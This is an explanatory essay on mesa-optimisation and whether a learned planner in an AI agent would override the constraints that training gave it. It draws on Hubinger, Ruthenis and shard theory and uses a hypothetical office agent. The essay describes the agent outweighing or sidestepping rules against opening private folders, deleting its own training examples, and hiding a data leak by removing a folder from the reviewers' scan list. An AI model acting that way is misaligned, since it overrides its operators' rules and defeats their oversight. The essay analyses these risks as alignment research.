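# Would a Learned Internal Optimiser Override the Heuristics That Constrain an AI Agent?

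## What an internal optimiser is, and what overriding a heuristic would mean

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large neural network, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening files, running code and sending messages. Developers train the agent rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training gives it many heuristics, which are learned tendencies to act in particular ways in response to particular features of a situation. Some heuristics are constraints, which block or disfavour a kind of action. Training may also give the agent an internal planner, a process that searches possible courses of action for one that reaches a goal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, disagree about what happens when the planner and the constraints conflict. Some expect a good enough planner to override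 the constraints, especially in situations that training did not cover.

Suppose a company trains a software agent to find documents, compile reports and answer email. During training, the agent loses points whenever it opens a folder marked private or sends a file to anyone outside the company. By the end of training, it does neither. But the company does not know why the agent leaves private folders closed, so it cannot be sure whether the agent would open a folder marked *confidentiel*, or open a private folder if that were the only way to meet a deadline.

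### How training can produce an optimiser

Developers train a model by choosing a training objective, which scores what the model does, and then searching for parameters that raise the score. The search procedure, usually gradient descent, adjusts the parameters in small steps. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this procedure the base optimiser and ask what follows if the model it finds is also an optimiser.

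"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through some space of possibilities, such as plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. The definition depends on how the system works, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser, however reliably it keeps water in a bottle. It runs no search; its designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally run no search either. A network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best by some criterion does qualify. If gradient descent produces such a network, there are two optimisers. Gradient descent searches over parameters during training, and the network searches over plans whenever it runs.

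Hubinger and colleagues call a learned internal optimiser a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) explains the word as an optimiser one level down. It picks plans using its internal objective, or mesa-objective. This is whatever criterion happened to produce good scores in training, not one written by a programmer, and it can differ from the training objective.

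Some networks search because their designers built the search in. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, an agent that runs a tree search over its own internal representation of its surroundings. They thought that a sufficiently expressive network could learn to do something similar on its own, but in 2019 this was a conjecture based on theory.

An agent that follows stored rules can behave the same as one that searches. A short list of rules is enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would not improve play. A network trained on one maze could store the route as a list of turns, or it could learn a procedure that finds a route through any maze. Both would get the agent to the exit of the training maze. If a wall is moved to block the stored route, the list leads the agent into the wall, while the procedure finds a new route. Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar contrast between plants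 and humans, though they offer it only as an evocative analogy. Plants carry out responses that natural selection fixed in advance, whereas humans also plan, so they can build computers even though evolution did nothing to prepare them for it.

The worry about constraints arises because a planner can apply its full ability to a situation that nobody foresaw, while a constraint that training tied to the word "private" is a single response triggered by that word.

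### Goal misgeneralisation

A situation is novel, or out-of-distribution, when it differs from the training cases in a way that matters for what the agent should do. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An objective that rewarded reaching anything red would have produced the same scores throughout training. If the agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the doors as intended, get lost, or navigate skilfully to the red objects.

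That last outcome is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent stays capable in a novel situation but pursues an unintended goal. Evan Hubinger, interviewed by Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, described a variant in which a green arrow marks the exit of every small training maze but later appears in the middle of larger ones. He calls an agent capability-robust if it can still solve the larger mazes, and objective-robust if it still heads for the exit. An observer who sees the agent only in the small mazes can't tell whether it is heading for exits or for arrows. Hubinger made the same point about planners, saying that a model with an internal objective and one with only a set of heuristics may act identically in training and then generalise very differently. He therefore defines optimisers by how they work internally.

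However, neither maze requires planning. An agent with no search, only a reflex to turn towards red, could also end up at the red object. Goal misgeneralisation describes behaviour, so a clear case of it doesn't prove that the agent has an internal optimiser.

### The little man inside the agent

Saying "the planner overrode the rule" suggests a small agent inside the large one that reads the rules and chooses to ignore them. The traditional name for this inner agent is the homunculus, Latin for "little man". *Homunculus Fallacy*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines the mistake as explaining agency or consciousness by appeal to a module that solves that very problem. Its standard example is an account of vision in which the eye passes an image to the brain and something in the brain "sees" it. That something would presumably need eyes and a visual cortex of its own, and so on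 without end.

Much the same objection applies to the office agent. If we say it opened the private folder because its planner chose to, we still have to explain why the planner chose that, when it came out of the same training that penalised opening private folders. Appealing to what the planner wants only raises the question of what controls the planner. We can avoid this by describing the mechanism, including what generates the candidate plans, what scores them, and where in that sequence the constraint acts. The constraint might prevent some plans from being generated, lower their scores, or stop an action at the last moment. "Overriding" it would be a different event in each case.

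Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser as a network that implements an optimisation process, not as a subagent that has emerged within the network. They wanted the term to replace "optimization daemon", which they found anthropomorphic, but the older idea persisted. In *JDP Reviews IABIED* (2025), a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, jdp complained that alignment researchers had invested too much in "deceptive mesaoptimizers". Jeremy Gillen replied in the comments that any agent that plans and was created by gradient descent is a mesa-optimiser. jdp accepted this as the literal meaning but held that people had almost always meant a daemon, a part of the network that undermines the training goal. Gillen agreed that many readers had attached the new word to the old idea. Under the literal meaning, asking whether the planner overrides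 a heuristic means asking how computations within one network combine.

### Whether the planner is a separate part

Many researchers doubt that anyone will find a separate planning module inside a network. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably doesn't run a tree search. The move comes from heuristics, but years of slower searching shaped them, so the move approximates what a search would have found.

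The main technical reason is depth. A transformer, the architecture of most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A clean search repeats one step over and over, and a network without a loop would have to store a fresh copy of that step in layer after layer. A network that spent its layers on a few steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that spent them on good heuristics. Heuristics can go a long way, too. The post points out that the Go program AlphaGo Zero still plays very well with its tree search switched off. (That leaves open whether the network simulates moves internally or just has superb heuristics.)

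On this view, training produces a messy stack of heuristics with search-like parts, varying by context and growing gradually as models improve. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit) will not rediscover the textbook algorithms. It also predicts that a language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one search procedure could serve both. A commenter on the post was unconvinced, and cited experiments in which transformers, given a few examples of a new task, matched a small network trained with 5,000 steps of gradient descent on the same examples. That looks more like a general procedure than a collection of heuristics.

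The depth argument covers only a single pass through the network. An agent that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for each piece of text and can use what it has written as working memory. The post describes this as a route to longer plans. Engineers can also add a planner as a separate part of the system. In the design that jdp has in mind for future AI, a language model proposes steps and a tree search chooses among them.

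Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object to the more basic idea that a network has a "goal slot" whose contents direct a separate mechanism for achieving goals. They argue that this separation would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal but might serve another. They expect networks to learn heuristics that activate in particular contexts, and they treat talk of an AI's goals as a way of summarising its behaviour. In their view, even explicit search would not give a network what they call an "inner actress". Their example is a hospital system that asks a language model for *N* operation plans, has a classifier estimate each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice suit, and adopts the plan with the lowest estimate. Its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits, but its behaviour depends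 just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. They argue that if *N* becomes enormous, the system will choose a plan that exploits the classifier's errors, such as one that keeps the staff cleaning the operating room and never has them operate, rather than a plot to blackmail the administration.

This is a good argument against the homunculus, but it is less reassuring about constraints. No hospital would accept a plan under which nobody operates, yet more search brought that plan to the top without any inner agent.

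If the sceptics are right, heuristics do much of the planning, so asking whether the planner will take over from the heuristics is a badly posed question. One can still ask which prevails when search-like computation favours an action in a novel situation and a learned constraint disfavours it, and whether the balance shifts as agents plan further ahead. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* identifies long-term planning as the ability that adds most to the danger, however it is implemented internally. The answer could also vary between constraints. For example, an agent might obey a constraint against sending files outside the company but override one against opening a private folder.

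### Four forms of override

Suppose a manager tells the office agent to get the quarterly accounts to an outside auditor by five o'clock. Some of the figures are in a folder marked private, the auditor is not on the company's network, and nothing like this came up in training. An override could happen in four ways.

The planner may outweigh the constraint. Suppose opening a private folder takes 4 points off a plan in the agent's internal scoring, and no task in training was worth more than 3. The constraint will have looked absolute during training. But if the accounts task is worth 10, a plan that opens the folder scores 6 and giving up scores 0, so the agent opens it even though the penalty hasn't changed.

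Alternatively, the planner may find a plan that does not trigger the constraint. The agent leaves the folder closed and has the company's search tool display every document that contains the word "revenue". It then posts the accounts on a web page that the auditor can read, without sending a file. A constraint triggered by opening folders and sending files would not apply to these actions. The agent need not be trying to evade the constraint, because a search that penalises some plans will tend to settle on plans it does not penalise. A larger penalty for opening private folders would make the constraint harder to outweigh, but it would not affect plans that use the search tool.

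Replacing the constraint with an inferred purpose takes more understanding. The agent may work out that the company marks folders private to protect employees' personal details, and so open one that contains sales figures. A sensible human assistant might do the same, and the company might be glad of it. But the training record is consistent with more than one purpose, including "protect personal details" and "avoid losing points". An agent guided by the second will open any folder if doing so loses no points.

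The most extreme way to override a heuristic is to remove it. An agent that can edit the data for its own next round of training could delete the examples that penalise opening private folders. After that training, it would lack the constraint even on small tasks, whereas an agent that had only outweighed the constraint would still follow it on those tasks. How far a planner would go towards removing its heuristics is disputed. *Value Formation* models an agent that develops from a bundle of heuristics into a superintelligent mesa-optimiser, while shard theory explains an agent's values as learned influences, each active in some contexts, that help determine which plans the agent makes.

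A constraint can fail without a plan overriding it. For example, the agent might open the folder marked *confidentiel* because its constraint responds only to the English word and does not generalise to the French one.

### What the evidence has to answer

The prediction that planners will override constraints depends on three questions. One is whether planners arise at all in trained networks, and under what kinds of training. This is hard to check. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2019 that optimisers had no general and precise definition, and that researchers' limited ability to see inside networks would make it difficult to tell whether a given model was one.

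Whether constraints hold in new situations is easier to study, because an experimenter can train an agent, change the situation and count the violations without examining the network's internals.

The hardest question is whether the planner causes the failures. An agent can have both a capable planner and a constraint that fails, and the French folder example shows that the two may be unrelated. It would help to test the same agent on the same folder with less capacity to plan, for instance with no room to write out its reasoning. If the agent then leaves the folder closed while still able to open it, planning was part of the cause. If it opens the folder anyway, the more likely fault is that the agent learned to apply the constraint in response to the wrong cues.

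## The argument that a planner must rewrite the heuristics it inherits

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment on the forum LessWrong, has argued that a planner will eventually override the constraining heuristics it inherits from earlier training. In Ruthenis's account, the planner begins as a tool that the heuristics use, and it gradually replaces them by getting better at what they were already doing. Ruthenis doesn't assume that the planner is hostile to them.

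### Why heuristics come first

Gradient descent is greedy because each update moves the parameters in the direction that improves the score fastest from their current values. It can't go through a period of worse performance to reach a better design later, and most of Ruthenis's argument follows from this.

Suppose the company's real aim in training its office agent is to keep confidential information inside the company. To pursue that aim directly, the agent would need a concept of confidential information, which rests on simpler concepts such as documents, readers and employers. Early in training it has none of these. But it can already detect the word "private" in a folder's name, and a reflex against opening such folders raises its score at once, so gradient descent builds the reflex. By the time the agent has a concept of confidentiality, the reflex earns nearly all the available points,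 so attaching a better response to the new concept would add little to the score, an effect researchers call gradient starvation.

*Value Formation*, the main statement of Ruthenis's model, therefore starts with an agent that has many heuristics and a world-model. The world-model is the agent's internal picture of its surroundings. Ruthenis represents it as a network of linked variables, such as whether a file is open or whether the auditor has the accounts. The notation below is slightly simplified.

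- A heuristic is a function *h*(*M*) → *a*. It reads a few variables in the world-model *M* and recommends an action *a*.
- The heuristic's activation strength, *s*, measures how hard it pushes for that action in the present situation.
- A contextual goal is a pair (*x*, *v*), where *x* is a variable and *v* is the value at which the heuristic tends to keep it. The further *x* moves from *v*, the larger *s* becomes.
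- General-purpose search is a function Search(*M*, goal) → *a*. It returns the actions that would bring the chosen variables closest to their target values if the world-model were correct.

Activation strengths have no common scale. One heuristic's strength might range from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, in which case the second outweighs the first whenever they conflict.

### Why training does not aim the planner at the training objective

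Ruthenis assumes that the environment is too complex for fixed heuristics, so training eventually builds general-purpose search. He thinks greedy training won't give this search the training objective as its goal, partly because the heuristics hold knowledge that exists nowhere else in the agent. The private-folder reflex reflects a fact about the company, that opening those folders loses points, but the agent doesn't represent it as a fact and just leaves the folders closed. A planner given the training objective directly would bypass the reflex and plan without that knowledge. *Value Formation* supposes that the heuristics already secure at least half of the possible reward, so bypassing them would sharply reduce performance.

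Gradient descent would also have difficulty building the training objective into the agent as a goal. This could take many updates, and the planner's search would contribute nothing until they were finished, so gradient descent has no series of small improvements to follow.

The heuristics are connected to the planner and can shape its search at three points. They can shape its input, for example by setting the goal "find the accounts without opening a private folder". They can steer the search away from plans that involve private folders, much as people avoid thinking about what scares them. Or they can block the action the search selects after it finishes. At this stage the heuristics control the planner, which only helps the agent do what it was already doing.

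### How the planner infers what a heuristic is for

The planner has access to the world-model and to a shared channel that records how strongly each heuristic is active. Neither shows what any heuristic is for. The heuristics developed separately, and nothing in training pushed them to be intelligible to the rest of the network. Gradient descent could make them intelligible one by one, but Ruthenis expects it would be faster to improve the planner's ability to infer how they work.

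The planner can make these inferences by running simulations. It imagines a situation, observes which heuristics respond, and compares what would happen if the agent obeyed or ignored them. In the comments on *Value Formation*, Ruthenis gives the example of a camper in a forest who hears crunching at night and is instantly on guard without knowing why. On reflection, the camper realises the reaction protects against ambush. They can then use that knowledge to plan, for instance by not camping beside a waterfall that would drown out an approaching animal, and they can teach it to a child. They can also ignore the crunching in a forest they know has no predators.

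This last ability is the one that threatens constraints, because a camper who knows what the alarm is for can decide that it doesn't apply.

The purpose a planner infers from its heuristics may differ from the one its developers had in mind. A heuristic for playing chess refers only to the board, so a planner that studies it will infer the goal of winning at chess, whatever the developers' reason for rewarding wins.

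### How rules merge into purposes

The office agent has one rule that keeps the number of private folders it opens, *p*, at zero, and another that keeps the number of files it sends outside the company, *e*, at zero. Their contextual goals are (*p*, 0) and (*e*, 0). Suppose each rule activates with strength 4 when the agent breaks it. The planner looks for a variable further down the causal chain that the two rules jointly control, and finds that the number of data leaks, *l*, has stayed at zero whenever the agent followed both. It adopts the merged goal (*l*, 0).

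In *Value Formation*, a merged goal is about as strong as the sum of the goals it came from, so the goal of preventing leaks has a strength of about 8. The agent now puts more weight on preventing leaks than it did on either rule, but it no longer cares about *p* and *e* for their own sake. If opening a private folder would prevent a leak, it will open the folder. Ruthenis compares this to a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows, concludes that he really values status, and would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne.

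When the planner cannot find a common purpose behind some rules, it keeps both goals and looks for the plan with the lowest total activation strength, even if that plan breaks a rule. In this model, the planner therefore overrides constraints in two ways, by outweighing some and replacing others with an inferred purpose.

Ruthenis takes the argument further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. A heuristic responds to the concepts available when training formed it, but a capable planner keeps forming new ones. The office agent might come to treat the company's records as a single database, with folders as one of many ways to display it. A plan written as a series of database queries contains no step called "open a folder", so the old rule is never triggered. Ruthenis expects the same of a learned tendency to protect people. It would block only the kinds of harm it could detect,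 and the planner could then remove it without resistance, much as a person uses exposure therapy to get rid of a phobia.

### One new case after a thousand

Whether the merger is a problem depends on which purpose the planner infers. Suppose the office agent behaved correctly in all 1,000 of its training cases. Its behaviour is consistent with having learned to follow the two rules, to prevent data leaks, or to avoid whatever the company's reviewers flag. Each of these three hypotheses predicts exactly what the agent did in every case, so the cases can't favour one over another. An observer who began with odds of 5 to 3 to 2 on the hypotheses would still have those odds after all 1,000 cases, and after another 100,000 of the same kind.

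Then the agent discovers that a folder marked private, full of customers' bank details, has been readable by anyone on the internet since morning. To change the access setting, it would have to open the folder, and the company's review software flags every opening of a private folder. The software also scans a list of folders each night and flags any that outsiders can read.

| What the agent learned | What it does | What happens |
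|---|---|---|
| Follow the two rules | Leaves the folder closed and tells its manager | The leak continues until the manager acts |
| Prevent data leaks | Opens the folder and shuts off public access | The leak ends, and the agent has broken a rule |
| Avoid what reviewers flag | Takes the folder off the list of folders to scan | The leak continues, and nobody hears of it |

The second agent replaced a rule with that rule's purpose, and the company would probably thank it. The third agent also replaced a rule with a purpose, and it is by far the most dangerous. But it didn't open a private folder or send a file outside the company, so an inspector who counted violations of the two rules would find fault only with the agent that stopped the leak.

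A more powerful agent can cause harm even when it pursues the intended purpose. If it cared only about preventing leaks, it might delete customer records, because deleted records cannot leak.

If the training cases don't decide which purpose the agent adopts, the outcome may depend on how simple each candidate is and how much it preserves of the agent's existing values and goals. *Value systematization* proposes this trade-off between simplicity and conservatism for a similar process of merging. What counts as simple depends on the concepts the agent already has. An office agent with long experience of reviews would already have the concept of a flag, and might find "avoid flags" simpler than any account of confidentiality. In one of the post's examples, an AI merges obedience and appearing trustworthy into a goal of getting high reward. But the post also suggests that such a goal might not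 last, because reward is poorly defined once training stops. An agent that wants to avoid flags would likewise get no guidance from that goal in an office without reviewers, so further merging may push it towards goals that still apply there.

The order of events can also matter. Ruthenis imagines someone who loves spider pictures and facts, concludes that they like spiders, and only later moves to a country where they meet some and are terrified. Had the fear come first, they might have settled on a more guarded view. Likewise, an agent that learned about reviewers before leaks could end up with a different purpose from one that learned about them in the opposite order.

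### Whether the merging ends in a single goal

Ruthenis expects the agent to keep merging rules, beyond the two about files, towards a single goal that governs everything it does. Alignment researchers call such an agent a wrapper-mind. *Value Formation* argues that efficiency pushes agents in this direction. An agent with conflicting heuristics will undo its own earlier work, and others could exploit it through a Dutch book, a set of deals that each look acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. A few abstract goals also apply in more situations than a long list of rules about familiar objects.

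Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (December 2022) adds an argument from training. Suppose training places the agent in many environments, some unlike any it has met before. Any collection of heuristics will eventually fail in one of them, and only an agent that explicitly pursues the training objective will do well in all of them. In some environments the agent will also be short of resources, so effort spent on any goal other than the training objective will lower its score, and training will gradually remove such goals.

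A commenter raised two objections. The first was that high scores in varied environments don't reveal an agent's goal, because a clever agent with a quite different goal would score equally well by working out which behaviour earns reward and behaving that way for as long as it was useful. Ruthenis agreed that training would usually miss the intended goal, but expected the result to be some approximation of it. The second objection was that the argument is close to a tautology, because whenever training produces an agent without a single goal, a defender can reply that the environments weren't varied enough.

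Ruthenis then restated the claim, arguing that an agent that often meets unfamiliar situations needs a way to generate new heuristics while it runs, and that this generator must rank above the heuristics so that it can edit or suppress them. The commenter accepted that the agent needs a generator, but not that the generator must rank above the heuristics. In the commenter's view, the existing heuristics could call it as a subroutine when needed, store its output, and carry on as before.

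The Dutch book argument is also weaker against constraints than it looks, because consistency limits how an agent trades off its goals but not how many goals it has. An agent that always subtracts the same number of points for opening a private folder is consistent, whether that number is 4 or 4 million. *Value systematization* suggests that AI systems may merge their values less than people do, because human brains face tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks and so have more need to simplify. Even people leave many of their preferences unmerged, such as their tastes in food.

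The claim about a single goal is probably the weakest part of Ruthenis's argument, but the prediction about overrides doesn't depend on it. An agent with fifty separate goals will still open the folder if one of them has replaced the folder rule.

### What rewriting means when the parameters are fixed

Most language models do not learn permanently from the tasks they perform, because developers fix their parameters at the end of training. If the heuristics are in those parameters, it isn't obvious how a planner could rewrite them.

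Ruthenis addresses this in an earlier post, *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, which describes a planner that retrains the agent's heuristics by imagining situations and practising in them. According to a footnote, the planner would leave frozen parameters unchanged and pass later steps of the computation a message summarising how the agent should now behave. For the office agent, the message could be a line in its working notes: "The folder rule is there to prevent leaks, so opening a folder is fine if nothing leaves the company."

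Overriding a constraint with a note is rewriting only in a weak sense. The original constraint is still in the parameters and is activated whenever the agent encounters a private folder, so the note has to override it each time. Deleting the note and repeating the task would show whether the override depended on the note.

Fixed parameters also weaken the constraint, because it can't adapt to the planner's new concepts. *Value Formation* contrasts this with human learning, in which old habits can adjust to new ideas but can also die out. When someone adopts a merged value and lives by it for a while, new habits form around it and take the reinforcement that would have maintained the old ones. In a model with fixed parameters, the merged purpose is only a thought, so the agent can return to the original heuristics and correct a bad merger.

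The override can become permanent only through further training. *Value systematization* describes how a model could reason about how to trade off its goals in a novel situation, and how gradient descent could then build the conclusion into the model's parameters. Whether an inferred purpose permanently displaces a constraint may therefore depend on whether developers train the agent on records of its own reasoning.

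### Whether deliberation is too slow

Ruthenis gives speed as a reason for merging, since a planner that had to check a long list of inherited behaviours before each act would be slower than one with a few goals. But speed is also a reason to keep heuristics, because an agent that reasoned from first principles about every folder would get little done. In the comments on *Value Formation*, Ruthenis accepts that agents which purged their fast reactions and relied on slow deliberation wouldn't live long, because they would need those reactions in a fight.

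*Value systematization* answers the worry about speed by pointing out that an agent can do the reasoning once and store the result. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they add to overall welfare, usually follows stored rules of thumb instead of calculating the effects of every act. Rules can also be slow, because a person who lives by several and has no way of ranking them may be stuck for a long time when two conflict.

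Speed therefore protects a constraint that acts within a fraction of a second, such as a robot's reflex to stop when someone steps in front of it, but it does very little to protect a rule about folders when the agent has until five o'clock. Storing results also lets the old rule survive as a default. The agent leaves private folders closed unless the planner decides on an exception. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes general intelligence similarly, as deferring to a heuristic only when it judges the heuristic to be the right tool. Such an agent would look obedient on nearly every ordinary day, so a long record of obedience couldn't show whether the rule still bound it.

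### Whether general intelligence is all-or-nothing

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* also assumes that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis therefore expects constraints to work for a long time and then fail suddenly, and expects experiments on today's systems to give little warning.

The main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while a system that falls just short cannot carry out some computations at all. Ruthenis thinks the ability to model unfamiliar things and plan with them has a similar threshold. To illustrate, he imagines a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. The person will win easily without practice, because they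 can see from the rules that the centre square is a good one to take.

One commenter thought the analogy with Turing-completeness supported the opposite conclusion. The threshold for Turing-completeness is so low that a machine with only one kind of instruction can pass it, but someone still has to write the programs. If intelligence is similar, AI systems may have passed the threshold decades ago, and their progress since then has come from accumulating better concepts and strategies. The commenter suggested that humans pulled ahead of other animals in the same way, once language let them pool what they had learned. Ruthenis replied that planning with a concept as soon as it forms is a separate ability, which animals lack. The commenter thought animals had this ability too, and the exchange ended without agreement.

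The progress of language models hasn't settled the matter either. Ruthenis thinks that they adapt by filling in templates from training and can't produce a kind of template they have never had. A model that reads that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, for example, because it has learned to treat any string of letters as a variable. In *A Bear Case*, written before GPT-5 came out, Ruthenis forecast "nothing paradigm-shifting" from GPT-5.5 or GPT-6. The advances of 2026 have gone well beyond that forecast. But in a comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he called the rapid progress indisputable and said he was more certain than ever that language models would not scale to general intelligence. If rapid progress doesn't change his estimate, it is hard to say what would count against the threshold. *A Case for the Least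 Forgiving Take On Alignment* concedes that, short of superintelligence, outside observers would struggle to tell a general intelligence from a very sophisticated set of heuristics.

An agent doesn't have to cross a capability threshold to override its constraints. It can infer why a company marks folders private without being able to invent a new science. If the ability to make such inferences grows gradually, agents should first override the constraints whose purpose is easiest to guess, and developers would see minor failures before serious ones. Ruthenis's pessimism about learning from weaker systems therefore depends on the threshold.

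### Reading a heuristic without rewriting it

The planner gains a lot from reading the heuristics. If the office agent can predict that it will refuse to open a private folder, it can ask a colleague for the figures in the morning instead of discovering late in the afternoon that it can't finish the task. This doesn't weaken the rule, so Ruthenis needs a further reason for the planner to act on the inferred purpose when it conflicts with the rule.

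His reason is again variety in training. In the comments on *Value Formation*, he imagines a person being trained to make others happy through exposure to one society's norms. The person would learn only those norms, because following them works well enough. If training moved the person through many societies with different norms, following the old ones would keep failing, and the person would do better by asking what norms are for and working out new ones in each society.

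This is a plausible account of why training might teach an agent to replace a rule, but it applies only when the agent loses points by following the rule. The office agent lost points every time it opened a private folder, so no training case rewarded it for treating that rule as a means to an end. The danger is that it learns to do this from other rules. If each department files its reports differently, the agent may learn to work out what a filing rule is for and ignore its exact wording. It might then treat the folder rule the same way. Ruthenis's model doesn't settle whether habits of this kind spread from conventions to constraints, so finding out would take experiments.

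Another commenter used gradient starvation to argue against the model. If a planner under the control of heuristics already scores well, there is little error left to correct, so training would not push the planner to represent the heuristics' goals. Ruthenis replied that in sufficiently varied environments the heuristics would keep failing, so there would always be error to correct. The commenter suspected that Ruthenis and shard theory disagree on this point. Shard theory, which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises, allows for the heuristics to stay in control.

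It is also unclear whether a planner that has read a constraint would keep it as information in its world-model or adopt it as a goal. A constraint kept only as information, such as "opening private folders tends to go badly", would be much easier to override, because the planner could disregard it whenever it predicted that things would go well. A goal would count against a plan even then. Ruthenis wondered whether a heuristic for folding a blanket should count as a value and decided, with some hesitation, that every heuristic is both a piece of knowledge and a weak candidate for a value.

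The same commenter asked why searches working for the old goals wouldn't stop the planner from merging those goals away. Ruthenis answered that a search launched to solve one problem, such as escaping danger, has an objective that doesn't depend on what later searches do. But he granted that some people refuse to give up a moral rule however good the argument against it, and thought an AI might be made to stop merging at a similar point.

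### What an argument of this kind can establish

Ruthenis infers what training builds from what it rewards. Such an argument can show that a series of changes, each improving the agent's score, could end with the planner overriding the rules. But it can't show that gradient descent would make those changes, because other designs may score as well and be easier to reach. Ruthenis labels *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* highly speculative and warns that the details of its story are very likely wrong.

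A long chain of plausible steps is also less probable than it feels. Suppose a reader counts six steps in the argument and gives each an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all six hold is then 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The constraints could still fail in ways that the argument doesn't cover, so this figure isn't an estimate of how safe they are.

This uncertainty affects what developers should do. *Value Formation* concludes that shaping an agent's early values is a hopeless way to make it safe. It proposes training an AI until general-purpose search appears, erasing every learned heuristic that might become a value, and then aiming the search directly at a chosen goal, probably corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction). If planners do replace the rules they inherit, erasing the heuristics removes a source of unpredictable goals. But if planners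 mostly read the rules and keep obeying them, it would remove working constraints and leave the AI's safety dependent on that single goal.

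## The case that heuristics keep control of the planner

Shard theory shares most of Ruthenis's starting assumptions, including an agent that has many heuristics and learns to plan. But in shard theory the heuristics do the planning, so there is no separate planner that could take over from them.

*Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of posts, starts from human values. In an example from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, someone sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. The result is a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and favours certain outcomes there. Pope's interview with AXRP (2023) was about whether superhuman AI would ruthlessly optimise one coherent goal or look more like "a mishmash of contextually activated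 desires".

### Planning without a planner

In an exchange with Ruthenis, one defender of this view compared planning to how a language model writes without a planning module, by feeding each piece of text it produces back in as input. On this account, an agent plans by having its heuristics respond to an imagined situation, updating that situation with their output, and having them respond again.

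Constraints can then affect every step of a plan. The defender imagined an agent that values diamonds and has the idea of robbing a jewellery shop. The idea activates concepts such as "diamond" and "expensive", which also activate the agent's attraction to diamonds, so the agent is drawn to pursue the idea, though more weakly than if it could see a diamond. In the same way, the office agent's constraint would activate and discourage any plan that brought the concept of a private folder to mind, long before the agent was about to open one.

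Earlier in the exchange, Ruthenis had used a story to show how an aversion can fail to affect a plan. Someone who hates spiders agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. They never picture the night in detail, so they don't think of spiders, and the aversion is first triggered when they wake with one on their nose. If they had already worked out that they avoid spiders, they could have made "no spiders" a requirement before planning and turned down the bet.

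The defender agreed that an aversion can't affect a plan if the agent never thinks about the relevant feature. But the explicit requirement still depends on the aversion. An agent can learn to check each plan for spiders, but if it has no aversion to them, it will note that the plan involves spiders and carry on.

This is probably shard theory's best argument against a takeover. When a planner infers what a constraint is for, it learns a fact, but something else must make that fact affect its decision. In a trained network, that must be an influence produced by training. The argument leaves open which influence, though. The office agent's drive to finish the accounts could lead it to use the same fact to find a way around the folder rule.

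The haunted house example also shows that a planner can make a constraint stricter. An office agent that understood why folders are private might refuse to display their contents with the search tool, even though its original reflex was triggered only by opening folders.

### Why the heuristics would lose control

A commenter on *Value Formation* who shared many of shard theory's premises asked why the heuristics would "lose control" to the planner. In Ruthenis's model, the heuristics direct the planner's search at first. The commenter thought broader heuristics would keep directing it, including when the agent tried to work out what its narrower ones were for. The commenter also asked why a broader heuristic that favoured human welfare would ever support a plan in which people die.

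Ruthenis answered that nothing in the heuristics themselves would shift control to the planner, but that greedy training still pushes the agent towards planner control, because varied environments favour an agent that can work out new heuristics. He expects advanced agents to keep their heuristics for speed in familiar conditions, under a goal-directed planner that handles strategy and unexpected situations.

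Ruthenis also argued that a strong constraint can have gaps. Suppose an AI cares a great deal about people but, through some accident of training, has no reaction to plans that involve tearing off someone's thumb. It also slightly likes seeing fingers torn off. Its concern for people is far stronger than this liking but doesn't count against this plan, so a planner trying to satisfy all the AI's values would adopt it. He admitted that the example was unrealistic, but he meant it to show that the planner would find and exploit whatever flaws the concern for people had.

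The commenter distrusted the argument about training because it infers what training will build from what would score well, the weakness discussed in the previous section. Ruthenis said he had tried to reason about small local changes instead. The thumb example doesn't depend on the planner taking over, because a group of heuristics with nothing above them would reach the same plan, since one influence favours it and none opposes it. The example gives good reason to worry about gaps in constraints, but it doesn't show that the planner ends up in charge.

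A gap in the constraints is more dangerous when the agent searches harder. The commenter objected to Ruthenis's assumption that the planner picks the plan with the lowest total activation strength, because a search that thorough will find any bad plan the constraints wrongly allow. Ruthenis conceded that the wording was misleading. The planner also tries to save time and mental effort, so it often stops well short of the best possible plan. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might find a free slot in their calendar and then choose a shop near wherever they will be, without comparing every possible trip. But Ruthenis expects this protection to weaken as agents become more capable, because a very capable agent could find an extreme plan with trivial effort.

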